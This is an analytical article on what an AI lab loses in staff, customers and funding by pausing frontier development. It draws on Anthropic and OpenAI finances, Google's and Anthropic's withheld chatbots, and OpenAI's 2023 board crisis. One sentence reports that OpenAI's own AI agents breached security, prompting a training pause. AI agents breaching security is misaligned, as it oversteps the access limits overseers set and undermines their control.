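# Unilateral restraint by one AI developer: what happens to talent, customers and funding when a lab stops chasing the frontier

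## What it means for one AI company to hold back

Unilateral restraint is a company's choice to do less than it could, made without any agreement that its rivals will do the same. In artificial intelligence, people argue about roughly this case. The company with the world's most capable AI model stops training anything stronger from the start of January to the end of June, because its managers think the next model could be dangerous and want time to study the one they have. Two or three rivals with comparable money and chips carry on. The questions are what the company has lost by July and whether anyone is safer.

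Frontier labs train models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories also held that no lab could realistically slow down alone, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is less clear. On the day the company's shares began trading in November 2026, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A few weeks earlier,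 after reading the company's share prospectus, the blogger Mowshowitz had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not pace itself unless the rest of the industry did too.

### Three kinds of restraint

A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing more capable models. The company keeps selling its existing products, so customers notice nothing for a while. Researchers are affected immediately because they joined to build the next model and other companies are still building theirs, so the company risks losing staff before anything else.

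A company that withholds a release finishes a model but keeps it from the public or offers it only to selected users. Development continues, so researchers still have their work and the company keeps its technical position. But the company earns little from a model it paid to train, and customers who want that level of capability may buy it elsewhere as soon as someone else offers it.

A company leaves the frontier when it permanently stops trying to build the most capable models. It would probably lose funding first. Investors who value a lab at a trillion dollars are paying largely for models that do not exist yet, and they have little reason to keep paying once the company says it will not build them. The company may survive as a smaller business with fewer people and older or more specialised models.

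The boundaries are not sharp. A pause that lasts long enough becomes an exit, and outsiders may not know which it was until afterwards.

### How a frontier lab sustains itself

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June 2026, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes, and customers paid it another $16.3 billion in the first half of that year. The largest expense is compute, the chips and data-centre time that a lab uses to train and run its models. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in those six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

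Researchers then use the compute to train a new model, in runs that last weeks or months and sometimes fail. Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A better model also helps the company hire, partly because employees own shares that rise in value when its prospects improve. It also makes investors more willing to fund the next round, which pays for more compute.

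OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has described the same cycle at a company that is expanding. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts and its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to more than $20 billion, as Storyboard18 reported in *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. Those figures don't show whether capacity drove revenue or the reverse, since more chips let a lab serve more customers, whose demand then justifies buying more chips.

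A lab with a better model can now use it to build the next one faster, even before customers have paid for the current one. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

OpenAI's results in autumn 2026 suggest how quickly sales respond to a model. Sales surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, and people familiar with the matter blamed much of this on the weak reception of its successor, GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). November's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. OpenAI also reduced the amount it sought from investors, from $30 billion or more at a $1.4 trillion valuation to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, as The Business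 Times reported in *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

The dates only partly support reading this as the loop running in reverse. Sales had already been flat for most of a month by late October, when GPT-6.2 had not yet appeared. AI shares also fell throughout October and November, which would have hurt any fundraising.

### The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. Its third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than its second-quarter revenue, but it returned to an operating loss, of $567 million. The company attributed the loss to renting $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term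 compute*, 2026). It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). By early December the shares were about 45% higher.

OpenAI remains private, and most of its figures come from unnamed people who have seen them. Its quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter, up nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table's figures for Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled to a full year) and spending commitments come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

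| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion | Rijo; The Straits Times |
| Run rate | about $81 billion (31 October) | about $50 billion (end of November) | NDTV Profit; Hindustan Times |
| Valuation | $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, $1.5 trillion fully diluted, at the offer price | $1.25 trillion (current funding round) | The Tech Portal; The Business Times |
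| Cash and similar assets, 30 September | $131.8 billion, before the listing | more than $130 billion | The Tech Portal; Hindustan Times |
| Commitments, nearly all for compute | $900.9 billion to 2045, of which $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | NDTV Profit; Hindustan Times |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported run rates are not directly comparable. The press put OpenAI's at around $70 billion in late September, then cut the figure to $50 billion in October. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships, to make comparison with Anthropic easier. If that account is right, the two companies were close to level at the end of September, when Anthropic's run rate was $71 billion. Anthropic's total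 spending commitments are larger, but they cover a much longer period. Up to 2030, OpenAI has promised to spend considerably more, out of lower revenue.

### Where a pause breaks the loop

A lab that pauses stops using compute and researchers to build a better model, but the rest of its business can continue for a time. Serving existing customers is profitable. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running Claude for them. Training, research and internal use account for at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion half-year compute bill, so a full stop to development could leave up to two-thirds of the company's capacity idle. But Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so it could sell them some of the capacity its researchers had been using.

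The company's problem grows as its model ages. By the end of June in the example, everything it sells is at least six months old, while models younger than that have been supplying four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue. Four-fifths of the customers would not necessarily leave, because customers of one lab move to its newest model when it appears, and many would have kept paying for the old one if nothing better existed. In the example, though, a rival does offer a better model, and switching to it is easy. Usage charges made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and subscriptions made up the rest, according to *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026). Many customers have no long contract and can cut their spending at any time.

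The company's own bills are much less flexible. It must still pay for staff, about 5,300 people in Anthropic's case, and for compute. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for their largest cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage", in the wording Mowshowitz relays. Some deals are looser, such as its lease of computing power from SpaceX, which Anthropic can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*). But about 80% of an earlier, smaller total of $518 billion in compute commitments either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

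Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027, or about $35 billion per half-year if the payments fall evenly. It held $131.8 billion before the listing, which then brought in roughly $105 billion more, counting a private sale of shares to business partners. Six months without a new model would not exhaust those funds. The strain would probably come in later years, because the company signed its contracts expecting rapid growth. Tom's Hardware puts the average cost of the five largest deals at $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity, which is more than Anthropic's run rate in October.

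Slower growth also makes borrowing more expensive. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes (loans that the lender may swap for shares) to the chipmaker Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

### Lead and displacement

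A company's lead is the time a rival would need to match its best model. Suppose the nearest rival needs four months. If the company stops development at the start of January, the rival catches up at the end of April, and by the end of June the company is two months behind. Withholding a release doesn't shrink the lead, because development continues.

Leading AI developers seem to be ahead by a few months to a year. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. The blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that many other companies might match Mythos, a powerful model it had kept from general release, within 6 to 12 months. This second estimate calls for some caution because it is a company's guess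 about its competitors.

The calculation also assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's, but it might. A rival that learns by studying the leader's products will slow down when there are no new ones to study. A rival could also speed up by hiring the leader's restless researchers and signing its impatient customers.

When one company gives up some activity, displacement is the share of it that rivals take over. Suppose the pausing company gives up training runs that would have used 100 units of compute. Its rivals would have used 300 units anyway, but with the extra customers and staff they gain from the pause, they use 370. They have taken over 70 of the 100 units, so displacement is 70%, and the industry uses 30 fewer units for training than it would have. In practice, nobody can observe how much the rivals would have used without the pause, so it has to be estimated,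 and much of the disagreement about restraint is about that estimate. People who object that a pause only changes who leads are in effect claiming that displacement is close to 100%.

### What to ask of a case, and why there are so few

For any case of restraint, we can ask what the company lost in staff, customers and money, compared with what it would otherwise have had, and whether the activity it gave up shrank or only moved to someone else. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. A company might ruin itself while its rivals take over everything it dropped, or it might lose little by giving up something that nobody else takes up.

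There is little direct evidence from AI, mainly because no leading lab has chosen to stop for long. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). OpenAI briefly paused training in 2026 after its own AI agents breached security. Such short pauses may end before customers or investors have had time to react. Growth also hides losses, since a lab whose revenue rises 47% in a quarter could lose a tenth of its business to a pause and still report record revenue. Until Anthropic's filing, no standalone frontier lab had opened its accounts to the public, so outsiders had to rely on leaks and press releases.

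Two kinds of indirect evidence help, though each is biased. Some AI companies dropped out of the race because they ran short of money or fell behind, and their histories show where staff and customers go when a lab stops competing. They probably overstate the harm of a deliberate pause, since a lab that pauses from a strong position still has cash and a good product, and perhaps a cause that some employees will stay for. Companies in other industries have deliberately given up profitable products, long enough ago for the consequences to be visible. Those cases are better evidence of why companies hold back and whether their sales move to competitors. But they may understate the harm of falling behind, because a shop's other goods don't become outdated within six months of it giving up cigarettes, as an AI lab's products might after a pause.

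## Google and Anthropic keep chatbots unreleased, 2020 to 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had been working on a chatbot for several years and Anthropic had finished one some months earlier. Both companies had withheld their models from the general public, but each released a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

### Meena and LaMDA at Google

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project around 2018. Google first described the program, Meena, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which scored chatbots on whether their replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Most of what outsiders know about the next three years comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which relies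 heavily on unnamed insiders. The team wanted to release Meena, if only to a limited group, as OpenAI had done with its model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT and similar models), then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. From 2020 the two men tried to get it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google named Assistant, Search and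 Workspace as products that might use the technology, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023).

Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in late 2021, telling colleagues they were frustrated that they could not release LaMDA to the public. Pichai had personally asked them to stay but had not promised a release. They founded Character Technologies, which makes role-playing chatbots, and returned to Google in 2024 when their company stopped building its own frontier models.

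Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. It decided against this after one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, caused an internal dispute by concluding that the program was sentient, according to Lemoine's own account. Google instead offered AI Test Kitchen, a much narrower app in which LaMDA could break a goal down into a list of suggestions. People in the United States could sign up for it from August, according to EncycloReader.

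### Safety and commercial caution at Google

Google's official reasons for not releasing its chatbots were safety and fairness. Employees told the Journal that executives also feared for the company's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. At a staff meeting shortly after ChatGPT appeared, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that mistakes would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers. Dean said that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported.

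These motives overlap, since an answer that injures a user also damages the company, but Google's response to ChatGPT helps to separate them. ChatGPT's launch did not make LaMDA any safer, yet within ten weeks Google had announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that employees who tested Bard before its release had complained that it gave advice on landing a plane that would end in a crash, and answers about scuba diving that could kill.

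If Google had kept LaMDA back mainly because it might harm users, that reason should still have applied in March 2023, when it released Bard. But by then Google had far more to lose by waiting. Its safety objections were probably sincere, but they seem to have prevailed only while a release promised little commercial gain. Google argues that a research prototype is far from a reliable product and that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, so Bard may well have been safer than Meena.

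Google changed course in a hurry. Pichai declared a "code red", and Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. An advertisement for Bard misidentified the satellite that first photographed a planet outside the solar system. TechCentral reported that Alphabet lost $100 billion of market value on 8 February, the day Reuters pointed out the mistake and a Google event disappointed investors.

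That loss is weak evidence that investors punished Google for its earlier restraint, because it was one day's reaction to a botched launch. Alphabet's shares had risen 15% since the start of January, when ChatGPT was already very popular. They had fallen 40% in 2022, but ChatGPT was publicly available for only the last month of that year.

### The first Claude

Anthropic had about 50 employees in 2022. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* dates the end of training to the summer. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the best public models had come closer to it, and launched it in March 2023.

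In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said the company waited roughly six months to release its chatbot because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. On a February 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he spoke mainly of the race. He said Anthropic felt free to release its own chatbot once another company had released one and the race had begun.

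Commercial caution explains much less of Anthropic's delay than of Google's. Claude was Anthropic's first product, so the company had no established sales to protect, and a successful launch would have brought it money and fame. The timing also fits a fear of starting a race, because once ChatGPT had started one, keeping Claude private could no longer prevent it.

Nearly all the evidence about motives comes from Amodei and Anthropic, and a reputation for caution helps the company recruit and sell. But Amodei did not invent the concern afterwards. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it generally did not publish its work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up the field, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do.

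Money may have influenced Anthropic's decision to start deploying Claude. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had put $500 million into Anthropic, went bankrupt in November 2022. In the forum discussion *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a commenter writing from memory said that a limited deployment of Claude began about two months later, roughly a month before Google invested. This sequence does not establish why Anthropic acted.

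Amodei calls the delay "very commercially expensive" and thinks Anthropic probably lost the lead among consumers because of it. Perrigo puts the likely cost at billions of dollars but gives no calculation. Any such figure depends on the assumption that Claude would have had a success like ChatGPT's, which surprised even OpenAI. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped earlier in 2022, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, and Claude might have flopped too if Anthropic had launched it that summer.

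I know of no reports that anyone left Anthropic over the decision.

By May 2024, Anthropic had grown to around 500 employees and raised more than $7 billion. According to Perrigo, many people in the AI safety community took the decision to hold Claude back as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. Amodei says the decision set the company's culture. It probably helped with recruitment.

### How long the delay lasted

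The table lists the launches that Google and Anthropic might have made, and how far ahead of ChatGPT each would have been.

| Possible launch | Time before ChatGPT | Dated by |
|---|---|---|
| Meena, to a limited group, 2020 | two to three years | Fox Business |
| LaMDA, at Google's conference, May 2022 | six months | Fox Business |
| Claude, spring 2022 | six to nine months | Anthropic |
| Claude, summer 2022 | about three months | Perrigo |

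The longer delays are probably overestimates. Meena was earlier and weaker than LaMDA, and few people might have noticed a limited release. A newly trained model also needs more work before the public can use it. Counting Amodei's six months back from March 2023 gives a possible Claude launch in September 2022, two to three months before ChatGPT. That agrees with his estimate, in the NDTV report, that the world probably gained "a few months".

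But Claude's existence may also have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT earlier. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Inside Retail, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside its model GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours of Anthropic's project and ordered staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could. They released ChatGPT two weeks later, about four months before the launch date OpenAI had considered. A commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* suspected something similar in 2023 but gave it only about a 30% chance. The four sources behind the Reuters account make it a good deal more likely.

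Withholding Claude slightly delayed the public's access to a capable chatbot, but training it may have sped up that access by more. If Anthropic had launched Claude in September 2022, the public would have had a capable chatbot two or three months sooner. If Anthropic had never trained Claude, the public might have waited four or more months longer, since OpenAI nearly decided against releasing ChatGPT, according to a Forbes report that Willison (2025) recalls.

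Even without ChatGPT, Google too would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line", Pichai said in an interview quoted in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Over about a year, displacement was nearly complete, because OpenAI released the kind of product that Google and Anthropic had held back, and then both companies released their own.

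Google did some safety work in the meantime. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that making the model larger improved its conversation more than its safety and factual accuracy. Google therefore trained a classifier to filter out unsafe replies, and let the model consult a translator, a calculator and a system for looking up information. Those methods did not prevent the dangerous answers that Bard's testers saw a year later.

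Anthropic's gain from keeping Claude private is harder to judge. The company lists Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, among the safety methods that work only on large models, so having Claude to experiment on was useful. But it does not name a result that depended on keeping Claude private, and researchers can still study a model after its release. The main benefit may have been that 50 people could work for a few months without having to serve customers.

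### Google's recovery

Google's first attempts to catch up went badly. Users criticized its Gemini model, released in December 2023, for historically inaccurate images, and AI summaries in its search engine included advice to eat glue and rocks. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was much stronger. Goldman describes how Altman responded by declaring his own "code red" and delaying other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

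The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in October 2025 and passed one billion by 11 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). ChatGPT had reached one billion in June. Google benefits from being able to put Gemini in front of people who already use Android, Search and Workspace. It has not disclosed how many of the billion pay, as The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever* notes. Traffic from software developers rose 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

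Google also regained the technical lead, at least for a time. Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, launched on 28 October 2026, came first on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of model performance, ahead of the Anthropic and OpenAI models it was compared with. Google then withheld it from general release, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, and gave access only to selected cybersecurity specialists.

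Search advertising has so far not suffered the damage that executives feared. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to about $63.3 billion. Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years and credited AI features, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Analysts had expected somewhat more revenue, and nobody knows how search would have done without chatbots. Still, if protecting search was a reason for keeping LaMDA private, the danger now looks exaggerated.

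A company with enough money can therefore recover a lost lead. Google's large profits let it survive three years of embarrassing launches. According to Infobae, Alphabet's capital spending in that quarter was $51.4 billion, mostly on data centres and chips. That was more than the $42.3 billion in cash its business generated, but it still made a net profit of $26.2 billion.

Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of whether a poorer company could have done the same. It raised a little over $700 million in 2021 and 2022, according to *Timeline of Anthropic*, while Alphabet's revenue in 2022 alone was about 400 times as much. Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI and pulled ahead in late 2025 with an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Inside Retail. Investors, including Google and Amazon, supplied the money it lacked. It recovered mainly by selling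 to businesses rather than by winning back the consumers it thinks it lost.

Both companies also had a working model when ChatGPT launched, because neither had stopped development. A lab that had paused training would have started further behind. Catching up would also cost much more today. In 2024 Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 at between $30 million and $300 million, and Perrigo reported that models two generations later might cost around $10 billion each. Investors might risk the smaller sum on a startup that had fallen behind, but few would risk $10 billion unless the company already had large revenues or a convincing plan to regain its lead.

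## Would the staff stay? OpenAI in November 2023 and after

Researchers at Google and Anthropic still had new models to build while their companies held their chatbots back, but many would not during a pause. The closest thing to a test of how many would leave is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when, within three days, almost the whole company threatened to quit.

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but it never told anyone to pause or slow down work on a model. The crisis still shows how fast a lab's employees can act together, and how much stronger they are against a board when they own valuable shares and another employer is waiting for them.

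### Five days in November

A nonprofit with a board of six controlled OpenAI at the time. At noon in California on Friday 17 November, four of the six dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders who owned no OpenAI shares, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had found Altman "not consistently candid" with them. The company's president, Greg Brockman, lost his board seat the same day and resigned within hours. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), three senior researchers then resigned too: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI; and Szymon Sidor.

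Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on its board, and it learned of Altman's firing 10 to 15 minutes before he did. GeekWire reconstructed Microsoft's response from documents in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later brought against both companies. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who came with him. On Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the job offer public.

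On Monday staff began circulating a letter that called on the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft if the board refused, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Even Sutskever now wanted the board to resign. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced Altman's return, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

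### What the board objected to

The law firm WilmerHale later interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the board had lost trust in Altman, and that the decision to fire him did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. These findings deserve some caution because the new board commissioned the review and released only the summary.

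Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial in Musk's lawsuit that Sutskever had written a report for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In it, Sutskever also accused him of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some directors, then, did worry about safety, at least in the sense that they distrusted the man in charge of it. But in none of these accounts do they propose training fewer models or training them more slowly.

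The staff letter did include one allegation closer to the question of restraint, that the directors had said letting OpenAI collapse would be consistent with its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The signers held the remark against the board, which is a small sign of how employees might respond to directors who ask them to sacrifice the company for the public good. But these directors had explained almost nothing, and a chief executive who announced a pause and gave reasons for it would be in a much better position to ask.

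### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

The dismissal also threatened employees' chance to sell their shares. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more, from employees and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The buyers had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. Three former employees who had planned to sell now expected a lower price or no sale at all, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. After Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale was back on track.

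Microsoft's offer protected employees if Altman did not return. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match the pay of everyone who resigned. Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* describes messages in which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Altman and Nadella that buying out the employees' equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's stake. The smaller sum averages about $32 million per employee, though individual stakes must have varied enormously.

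Nadella had his own reasons to be generous. He testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that other companies were recruiting and that Salesforce also offered to match OpenAI salaries.

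Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Sutskever said he reversed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Waiting out angry employees is much harder for a board when a richer company has promised to hire them all on the same pay than when they have nowhere to go.

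### How many would really have gone?

Brockman, Pachocki and a few others resigned on the Friday. Most of the people who signed Monday's letter threatening to join Microsoft never had to decide whether to leave. Current and former employees later told Business Insider that the threat was a bluff and that some people had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that they saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and that moving there could have cost them money. During the crisis, SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* had instead predicted that Microsoft would offer long-serving employees packages of $10 million or more, and dismissed the idea that people who like startups would refuse.

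Signers may find it easier to admit to the bluff, and to exaggerate it, after it has worked. Still, once several hundred colleagues had signed, adding a name carried almost no risk and refusing would have been conspicuous. So 97% is a poor estimate of how many would have moved to Microsoft, and a worse estimate of how many would leave a paused lab, where employees would keep their jobs, managers and shares.

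A rival would also find it harder to hire a whole lab today. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so the team could have carried on with much the same work. A competitor that hired from a paused lab would get no such licence. Hiring everyone would cost more too. If Lightcap's $25 billion reflected the $86 billion valuation, employees held nearly 30% of OpenAI in 2023. At the current valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same share would cost about $360 billion, and most companies could not pay even a third of that. Rivals are more likely to pick out a few dozen people.

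### Meta's offers and the data on who moves

Meta did that in the summer of 2025. Its models had fallen behind, and it set out to staff a new "superintelligence" laboratory with researchers from other companies. Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta disputed how widely it had made such offers. Within weeks, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Meta and became chief scientist of the new laboratory. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also promised recruits more computing power per researcher than any competitor could give.

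Pay and chips can evidently draw senior researchers even to a company that is behind, provided it is trying to catch up. But Amodei said at the time that many Anthropic employees had turned down Meta's offers, and that Anthropic would not match those offers to individuals.

Probably the best public figures on movement between labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that promotes its talent data to the founders it wants to back. Its May 2025 report, published before Meta's campaign, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees two years after hiring them, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But SignalFire works from job histories, which don't show why people moved. Anthropic was young, growing quickly and rising in value, so its employees may have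 come for the money, its reputation on safety or the work itself.

### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026, employees of several labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison.

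The signers did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most signers, were unlikely to lose their jobs for signing, because both labs endorsed the statement and Amodei signed it himself. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes figures, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz adds that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

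Those percentages are much lower than the 97% at OpenAI in 2023, but the two letters asked for very different things. In 2023 the employees wanted their chief executive back and had shares at stake. In 2026 they were asking a government to prepare for something that might never happen, and in a company of 10,000 people, someone who didn't sign was unlikely to be noticed.

Several signers explained why they would not want their own lab to stop alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. People with these views could sign the statement in good faith and still leave a lab that paused by itself, because they would consider the pause useless or too early.

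The list does show that worry about the pace extends well beyond safety teams. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and a paused lab would badly want to keep someone in that job. He wrote that rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society and that it would be prudent to be able to slow down.

### Resigning over safety

Jacob Coxon signed in July and resigned from Anthropic in September. He had worked on the pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), and left over the prospect of AI that improves itself. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

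Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and employees there receive their first shares after six, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept some financial interest in the industry, but he gave up far more than the people who only signed.

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. A pause would have eased that pressure inside Anthropic and might have kept him there. But it would not have stopped the other labs, and his complaint was about the whole industry.

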